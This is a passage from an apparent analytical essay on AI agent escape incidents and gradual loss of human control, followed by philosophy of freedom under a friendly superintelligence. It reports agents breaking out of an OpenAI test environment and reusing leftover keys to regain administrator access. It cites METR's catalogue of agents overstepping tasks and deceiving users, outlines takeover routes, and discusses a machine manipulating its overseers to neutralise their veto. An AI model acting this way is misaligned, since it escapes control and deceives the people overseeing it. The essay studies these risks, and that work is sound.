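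A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a better argument for reading less into the incident. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse to break into things, leaving only the test environment's barriers to contain it. The commenter compares this to locking an expert lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and being surprised when he picks the lock on the door. On this view, the incident shows little about how a properly safeguarded model would behave. OpenAI's technical report similarly calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents.

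The lockpicker comparison is a good criticism of the test, but a lockpicker knows that the door isn't one of the practice locks, and many of the agents wrote that they knew this too. The word "outlier" also seems too reassuring, because agents had been improvising message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of the same behaviour in other companies' agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in a shorter account published the same day as its technical report.

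### Forty-four smaller incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users intended. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been using it.

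This last finding supports both readings, because agents do misbehave knowingly and so far people could have seen it by looking. But the list doesn't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 successful cheats. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published reports, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. The list also excludes, by design, cases where people passively give up control, because an agent that does exactly what its user wants is never listed, however dependent the user becomes.

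In October 2026, METR also published a review of one company's assessment of its own risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block it, though it removed nothing.

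If people are safe only because the machines have limited ability, that protection will end once the machines become capable enough. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

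### How one failure leads to the other

Handing work to machines makes it easier for them to escape. The July agents got out through a service that people had given them because it was useful. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. As a company lets agents write more of its code, run more of its tests and check more of its alarms, a misbehaving agent has more ways to escape and fewer people can notice.

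In Cotra's route to a takeover, hidden agents would first compromise the systems meant to find them. The company would go on building more capable models and giving them more of its work. Governments and armies would also come to rely on the models, leaving people with few means of resisting a takeover.

An escape can also push people to delegate more. Attacks by agents move too fast for people to follow, so defenders turn to AI too. OpenAI now tells staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants a system that shuts down dangerous activity with no person involved. Such a system fits Bainbridge's advice for failures too fast for human operators. But people would then depend on one machine to stop another, and would get less practice at stopping machines themselves.

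A failure that people contain may make them more careful. After July, OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and began requiring monitoring for tests like these. Platformer reports that the METR findings also revived discussion of whether lawmakers should help slow development of the most advanced models.

People may also get used to failure. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people had ignored nearly all the warnings of the previous nine months. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages and briefly seemed like a turning point. Axios notes that a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, its chief executive was in Washington pressing for the quick release of its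 latest model. The same thing seems to have happened on a small scale at OpenAI in the first week of July, when staff fixed a fault in the software and restarted the tests without asking why agents had been exploiting it.

Getting used to failure can be reasonable. Suppose people think their defences are equally likely to be strong, in which case 1% of incidents get out of hand, or weak, in which case 20% do. After five contained incidents, they should be about 74% confident that the defences are strong. But this calculation assumes the sixth incident will be like the first five. If newer agents are much more capable, people can learn little about them from the earlier incidents, and may watch them less closely because of the confidence they gained.

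### Evidence that would separate the readings

Some of the few agents that considered alerting a person wrote that there was nobody to tell. OpenAI could rerun the tests, changing one thing at a time, to see whether agents would report a broken task or a misbehaving peer if they had an easy way to do it. If most did, the silence in July was largely a flaw in how people designed the test. If they still kept quiet, the problem would lie more in the agents. The experimenters would have to make sure that the agents weren't behaving well only because they recognised the experiment.

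Giving the agents a clear order to stop in the middle of an attack would be even more informative. If they obeyed, they would look badly supervised rather than beyond control, but if they hid or moved their work elsewhere, they would have escaped in the full sense.

Old alarm logs would be the most useful evidence about the people's role. If staff in 2024 usually halted a test after an alert like the one on 27 June, but by 2026 usually let it run, people were giving up control gradually, as the idea of passive ceding predicts. If they had always halted such tests and failed to only once, it was a mistake. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, but it hasn't published records that would show which happened.

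## Whether people use the control they formally have

If people are ceding control passively, they will keep the right to overrule machines but use it less and less. Researchers have looked for signs of this in hospitals, software companies and conversations with chatbots. They have found people accepting wrong answers, approving work without comment and possibly losing skills, though not all of this amounts to losing control.

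### Trust, acceptance, skill and authority

A city water operator who approves nearly everything the pumping system proposes could be in any of four situations:

- **Reasonable trust:** the system is usually right, and the operator looks harder when a mistake is more likely or would do more damage.
- **Uncritical acceptance:** the operator approves wrong proposals about as readily as right ones.
- **Lost skill:** the operator can no longer judge a proposal, or run the pumps, without the machine.
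- **Lost authority:** the operator's decision no longer affects what the pumps do.

Reasonable trust in a machine is not a loss of control, because a good machine helps people achieve their goals. Accepting its output uncritically weakens control if the machine makes mistakes that matter. Losing a skill matters if people need it to notice when the machine fails or to take over from it. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and doesn't count this as disempowerment. That seems right as long as the GPS works. A person who loses authority always loses some control, though somebody else may gain it.

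An approval rate isn't enough to tell whether an operator is usefully checking a machine's proposals. Suppose two operators each see 1,000 proposals, of which 40 are wrong, and each rejects 50. One rejects 35 of the wrong proposals and 15 good ones. The other rejects proposals at random and stops about two of the wrong ones. Both have approved 95% of the proposals.

### When the machine is wrong

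In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A classic example is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which gave wrong answers about half the time.

People who consulted the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Using it also made people more confident, despite its mistakes. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that when the assistant was wrong, people who consulted it accepted its answer 73% of the time, overruled it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong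 7% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting a machine's judgement as one's own. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* explains that they contrast it with *offloading*, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to aid their own reasoning.

Surrender can still raise people's average score. If the assistant is right half the time, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15 average out to a gain of 5. On these figures, there would be an average gain whenever the assistant was right more than 37.5% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026). The extra confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

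Doctors follow wrong advice in their own field too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

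A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Knowing about AI may not be enough to protect people from its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

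In another experiment, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy about equally in both groups, so part of the apparent problem with machines comes from how people take advice in general.

These experiments show that people can accept bad advice uncritically, but not how often they do so at work. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Doctors might be more careful when their readings affect patients, but less careful when the machine is hardly ever wrong.

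### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

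Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors, performing colonoscopies without AI, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, or six fewer patients in every 100. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the time of year might explain some of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

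| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. For experienced doctors, the results make a lasting drop as large as the one in Poland unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths.

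Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also never found more growths with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much, which could also explain the different results.

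Machines can also affect how people learn skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they compared only six doctors. In programming, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help understood the library less well, were worse at finding faults and, on average, weren't significantly faster.

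When people lose these skills, how much control they lose depends on what happens when the machine fails. A hospital can postpone some colonoscopies until its software works again. A developer who can't find faults has a more immediate problem, because finding them is a large part of supervising an AI that writes code.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

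Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight and may be actively monitoring the agent instead of checking every step. This is plausible, because approving hundreds of harmless actions can use up the attention a person needs to catch a dangerous one.

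The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical. It reports that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often, and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Not every interruption is a correction either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

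The comparison also depends on how much the agent does in a turn. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions each, interrupting 5% of turns means five interruptions per 1,000 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 30 actions each, interrupting 9% of turns means only three. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but step in less often per action.

The people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. Some may have trusted it from the start, while more cautious people may have stopped using it early.

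Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like reasonable trust, but interventions would also fall if people had stopped noticing subtler mistakes.

To tell better monitoring from inattention, researchers would need to know which actions were mistakes. They could plant harmless errors in an agent's work and randomly assign some users to approve every action and others to watch and interrupt. They would record how many errors each group caught, and whether it caught them before the agent did something irreversible. If the watchers caught as many as the approvers, approving fewer actions would be a better use of users' time. The researchers would also have to follow the same people for months, because if people passively cede control, the watchers should catch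 fewer errors over time.

### Twice the code for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers eventually reached the goal, and by then the company was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI.

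The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
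| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, even though reviewers were doing no less than before. People can lose control of a process because it grows faster than the attention they can give it.

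AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as comparable changes by people, so reviewers weren't going easier on them. The share of changes that developers later reversed also stayed flat as the amount of code grew, so approving more of them without comment may have been reasonable. But He and colleagues warn that reversals don't reveal every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

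Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself. Reviewers lost their authority over those changes, but the company's managers could still take it back. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit developers' spending on it, so other companies may be changing more slowly.

AI companies face the same problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves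 the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do that without understanding the result.

### Personal decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with users from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values.

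Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

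Most of these figures measure *potential* harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. For example, some people sent personal messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and told Claude, "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

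Users gave conversations with at least moderate risks more approval than average. This is evidence that a company training its model to please people might encourage them to hand over more decisions. The share of rated conversations that had these risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But different people may have been giving ratings by the end, so the rise doesn't show that anyone became more dependent.

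To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the same person asked Claude to make more decisions every month, as passive ceding predicts. They also don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They wouldn't count someone as disempowered for letting Claude plan every meal if that person was happy with the food, and there is little reason to do so.

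### Where people still check

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved".

This is good evidence that people are still involved in the process, but weaker evidence that they check the work closely, because a person can steer a change with a short instruction and never read the code. The situation may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*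 (2026).

In a survey of programmers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they checked whether AI comments on code they were reviewing were valid. But 79% used AI to understand the code or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Letting AI direct their attention can help overloaded reviewers, but it also affects what they miss, as it did with the breast-screening readers.

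Some changes make people check more. Shaw and Nave found that performance incentives and feedback encouraged people to be more critical of their assistant, but that its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

Bodkin and colleagues propose similar accountability for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need to check 90 for the same chance.

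These audits would measure understanding directly, which approval rates and comment counts can't do. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has published a requirement for such audits, so nobody knows how well they would work there. The audits would also slow research.

### From habits to a society's influence

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity's influence over its institutions, which none of these studies measures. Citizens who accept nearly everything their machines suggest might still be able to change the machines' goals at the next election. People might also check every answer carefully but have no influence, because their government no longer needs their work or listens to their objections.

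Small individual habits can also have large effects when everyone relies on the same AI. For example, 1,000 officials might each ask an AI the same question. Suppose each AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the officials accept 73% of the wrong answers, as people did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. If every official uses a different AI and the AIs' mistakes are unrelated, about 36 officials will accept a wrong answer to a typical question, and their colleagues can correct them. If they all use the same AI, none will be misled on most questions, but about 730 will accept a wrong answer on one question in 20. The average number of mistakes is the same, but far fewer people are left to notice the shared ones.

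A city could find out which kind of control it was losing by repeating a few tests every year. It could plant errors to see whether its staff still caught them, and have staff practice without the machines to see whether they could still do the work. The best evidence about authority would be records of how often an objection from an official or resident changed what the city did. The city could also measure how long its machines took to follow a new goal after an election.

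Researchers could extend these tests to a whole society's influence by borrowing a method from He and colleagues. They compared developers before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends by tracking coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Researchers could likewise compare cities that automate at different times, and check whether votes, complaints and protests still change decisions as often as before. If residents lost influence in the cities that automated but kept it in those that hadn't yet, that would be real evidence of gradual disempowerment. If they kept it everywhere, their growing reliance on machines would look much more like reasonable trust.

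A study of cities would have to start while some of them still worked without AI. In a study of one company's developers, He and colleagues had trouble measuring the newest model's effect because only 36 developers were still working without AI after its release.

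## Whether rule by a well-meaning machine would be a wrong

Suppose researchers found that residents had lost nearly all influence over their city to a machine, and were healthier, safer and richer as a result. No further measurement could show whether the machine's rule was wrong. Those who judge a government by how well it serves its people, as Scott Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog do, would see little to object to. Robert Sparrow thinks the residents would have lost their freedom, even if the machine never did anything they disliked.

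### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that people might never get control back once computers had it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who worry about such a future try to make sure that the machines will be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness wouldn't be enough:

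1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have that power, because it could defeat any attempt to limit it.
3. Kindness would affect how it used the power but would not remove it.
4. So people living under even the kindest superintelligence would be unfree, like the pets of a good owner.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old "republican" tradition of thinking about freedom. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces its holder to respect what the people affected think their own interests are.

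*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives two of Pettit's examples. A slave may have a kindly master who never interferes but could do so at any moment. A woman may praise her husband constantly because she fears his temper. Neither experiences much interference, but both arrange their lives around what someone else might do.

Pettit thinks that free citizens can look each other in the eye because none of them can interfere with the others and get away with it. A strong neighbour could knock you down, but he would probably be arrested, so you don't have to flatter him. Nobody could arrest a superintelligence, so people living under one would not have that protection.

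Pettit doesn't regard a government's interference as domination if citizens can effectively contest it. Sparrow says that a government's power must be "hostage to reason". The government has to justify itself in terms citizens accept, and they have to be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly machine could easily justify itself by asking everyone what they wanted, listening to their discussions and carrying out their decisions. But people still couldn't overthrow it if it stopped listening.

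Sparrow argues that even if engineers could build a machine that would never want to harm people, people would still depend on its wishes, since it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if its design made such a wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would really be an agent. The second doubt is weak, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. But if a machine's motives were permanently fixed and its idea of people's interests turned out to differ from their own, nobody could correct it.

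Sparrow also expects life as a pet to be unpleasant. People would try to please the machine, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. These harms depend on fear, so people who completely trusted the machine might avoid them. Sparrow's main claim is that even those people would not be free.

### Freedom as being left alone

Many philosophers reject Pettit's definition. Isaiah Berlin described a more common idea, *negative liberty*, under which people are free to the extent that others don't obstruct them. The two definitions lead to different conclusions in some simple cases.

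| Situation | Does anyone interfere? | Can the person stop it? | Berlin's negative liberty | Pettit's non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slave whose master never gives an order | No | No | Free | Unfree |
| A drinker who has a friend lock away the whisky and can ask for the key | Yes | Yes | Less free | Free |
| A citizen who pays a tax that voters can repeal | Yes | Yes, with others | Less free | Free |
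| A resident whom a superintelligence leaves alone | No | No | Free | Unfree |

The slave of a kind master is a difficult case for negative liberty, because few people would call him free. Defenders of negative liberty can reply that real masters are unreliable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a kind master turns cruel, or dies and leaves the slave to a cruel heir. Over 40 years, the slave has about a one in three chance of suffering under a cruel master. On this view, the master's power is bad because it makes interference likely, and if the chance were zero, the slave would have much less to complain about.

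If this reply is applied to machines, Sparrow's objection becomes a familiar doubt about whether the machine will stay friendly. Someone who thinks the slave would be unfree even if the risk were zero has to side with Pettit. I find it hard to keep that case in mind, and anyone's reaction to it may partly reflect disbelief that the risk could be zero.

Another objection is that a machine can't dominate anyone. According to Hamilton, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will of their own, so government by algorithm could reduce domination by replacing officials who act on moods and prejudices. They add that citizens need equal influence over the people who control the algorithm, or it will carry out those people's will. This view is reasonable for software that calculates taxes, but much less so for a superintelligence that forms plans and decides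 whom to stop, because such a machine has something close enough to a will for Pettit's definition to apply.

### Rule as a service

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority, an authority is legitimate if people do better at following the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose residents want to save water in a drought but can't tell how much each household should use. If a machine's rationing plan would meet their aim better than their own guesses, they have good reason to follow it.

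On Raz's account, a well-meaning and very capable machine might have a great deal of authority, but not over everything. Authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject, so an expert on drugs may have no reason to defer to a government's judgement about whether a drug is safe. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is probably one of them, so a machine would have no authority to assign people spouses, even if the marriages were happier.

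The theory also requires the machine to serve reasons that people actually have. A machine that wanted a fuller river for its own purposes couldn't claim authority by persuading residents to want one too.

Raz and Pettit can both be right, because Raz explains when people should follow an authority and Pettit explains whether they are free under it. A machine could give excellent directions for fifty years and have legitimate authority throughout, even though nobody could remove it. If its directions then got worse, it would lose its legitimacy on Raz's account but keep its power.

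### A god that people built

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If a machine dominates people even when it is kind, then God does too, despite being good. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe in God.

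Luck argues that people shouldn't want to be as free as possible, though he doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate them. He imagines two futures in which a superintelligence makes humanity rich, and people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In the first, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though people are less free in it. He would settle for what he calls *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have while the machine can still step in when that is right.

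The example is persuasive, but a follower of Pettit could partly agree with it. A humanity that could destroy any civilisation it chose would dominate all of them, so a machine that restrained it would reduce that domination but would itself dominate humanity. The example also gives the machine a reason only to stop an atrocity, which is much less than running people's lives. But a machine strong enough to stop all of humanity would be strong enough to run their lives as well.

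Luck's comparison is weaker for a being that people make. He borrows a philosophical conception of God as all-knowing, all-powerful and free from irrational influences, which implies that God always does what is best. No definition guarantees that a machine is good, so its makers have to train it and test it, and they may get this wrong. A person could accept rule by a perfect being and still refuse to be ruled by a machine that a company built.

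Some people would also be deciding to build the machine on behalf of everyone else, whereas people don't decide whether God exists. They would exercise enormous arbitrary power by choosing the machine's moral standards, before it had made any decisions. They would have treated everyone else this way even if the result were perfect.

Luck also compares the machine to parents, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. But children grow up, and courts can protect them from their parents in the meantime. Luck accepts that adults lack the vulnerability that justifies parents' power, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

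He isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become pets. Both think domination has a drawback, so they disagree about how serious it is.

Luck uses the example of a plane to show why it matters how bad losing freedom would be. People board planes even though they might crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were several days as hostages, they would refuse to board without needing to know the odds. Sparrow's argument would settle the matter this easily only if losing freedom were worse than losing everything a friendly superintelligence could provide. He says the benefits would have to be spectacular, but supporters of handover expect them to be.

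### Whether a veto would keep people free

If rule by the machine would be wrong because nobody could stop it, people could try to keep a permanent right to overrule it. A veto that worked would meet Sparrow's objection, because the machine would then be like a government that citizens can remove. He would reply that no veto can work against a superintelligence that tries to get around it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains why even a benevolent machine might want to make people less likely to overrule it. The paper treats the strength of a veto as people's capacity to use it multiplied by how likely they are to do so. As in the off-switch arithmetic, a machine that is certain of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected expects to achieve less if people are likely to overrule it. If the goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat it, but the machine can leave the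 off switch in place and make sure that nobody wants to press it.

Clark shows that a machine's concern for everyone's welfare could do little to deter it from manipulating its overseers, even though manipulation would harm them. He estimates that roughly 20,000 people work at the leading AI companies and their regulators, in a world of 8.1 billion. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, total human welfare would fall by only about 0.00025%. A machine that simply added up welfare would accept that loss if escaping the veto let it raise the total by 0.001%. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 overseers among them, the same manipulation would reduce total welfare by 2%, a much stronger deterrent.

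This calculation depends on several assumptions. The machine's work has to affect a large share of everyone's welfare, or the gain would be too small to make the manipulation worthwhile. The manipulation has to harm only the overseers. If living under a captured government is itself bad for everyone, a larger population no longer makes manipulation more worthwhile, because a loss of 1% for each person is a loss of 1% in total. Designers could also forbid manipulation outright instead of weighing its harm against the benefits. Clark worries that training would leave out a concern for self-government, because it is much harder to measure than health or satisfaction.

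Clark has shown that wanting people to be well off doesn't commit a machine to leaving them in charge. But some benevolent machines might still preserve the veto. A machine that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep it working, as in the off-switch result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

A drop in interventions doesn't show whether a veto still works, and the same is true for users of AI agents. A city's operators might stop overruling their pumping system because they can see it has improved, which is trust, or because it has learned to hide its faults from them, which is capture. Clark adds that when overseers can no longer judge what a machine is doing, their approval can't be informed trust, even if the machine isn't deceiving anyone.

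Clark compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man stands ready to force someone to make a particular choice, but she makes it for her own reasons, so he never steps in. Frankfurt thought she was still responsible for it. Similarly, people still have a veto if they leave it unused for their own reasons, but they have lost it if the machine arranged for them not to use it. On Pettit's account, they are then unfree however contented they feel.

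A lasting veto would therefore preserve freedom only if people understood enough to use it and the machine couldn't stop them. But if only 20,000 people held the veto and nobody could overrule them, the other eight billion would depend on the goodwill of those 20,000 instead of the machine's. To satisfy Pettit, the people with the veto would have to answer to everyone else.

Clark notices that the argument also applies to people's power over machines. A right to switch off a machine at any time, for any reason, is a clear example of arbitrary power. If the machine were the kind of being whose freedom mattered, the people who held that right would be wronging it under Pettit's theory.

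### Whether people should want to be masters

Nyholm (2022) argues in *A new control problem?* that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. People admire self-control, and many philosophers consider it part of virtue, autonomy or dignity. But people condemn an adult who wants complete control over another adult, even if nobody gets hurt.

Some AI systems can be seen as extensions of the people who use them. When a hospital keeps its software working towards the hospital's goals, it is exercising a kind of self-control, and Nyholm thinks this may be good in itself. But if a machine were a person, people would face what Nyholm calls the control dilemma, because controlling the machine would be wrong and leaving it uncontrolled might be dangerous.

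Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. He is mainly concerned about robots that represent people, such as Erica, which looks like a woman. If an owner demanded total obedience from Erica, the robot would feel nothing, but the owner would be acting out a wish to dominate a woman. Nyholm recommends not building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

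This is sensible advice about the shape of robots, but a serious danger would outweigh it, because an unpleasant symbol is better than a machine nobody can stop. The advice has also become harder to follow. Nyholm thought software would raise the problem less often than humanoid robots, but chatbots talk like people even without bodies, and some users have grieved when an update changed theirs.

One reply to Nyholm is that controlling other people often isn't wrong. Teachers control what pupils do in class, and employers control much of what their staff do at work. They don't want complete control, and shouldn't. An employer may require an accountant to follow the firm's procedures but shouldn't tell her which church to attend. Controlling a humanlike robot might be equally harmless if the control were limited to the robot's job.

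This reply works well for robots that only resemble people. It is less convincing for machines that really are persons. Employing an accountant is acceptable partly because the accountant can resign, complain or go to court, and a machine whose owner can rewrite its wishes can do none of these things. If machines became persons, people would have to give them comparable protections before using this reply.

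An opinion piece published by the American broadcaster GBH takes the dilemma further. It argues that machines incapable of having values are just appliances, while machines capable of having them are persons, so imposing human values on them would be slavery. This argument is too hasty, because parents pass on values without enslaving their children, and a machine has no values before training for its makers to override. Rewriting the values of a machine that already had them and objected to the change would be much closer to what the piece condemns.

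### Building servants that nobody can wrong

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants people to avoid the dilemma by not building machines that could be wronged. Her argument in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson 2010) is less harsh than the title. She explains that she uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, not people who are owned. She thinks servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person.

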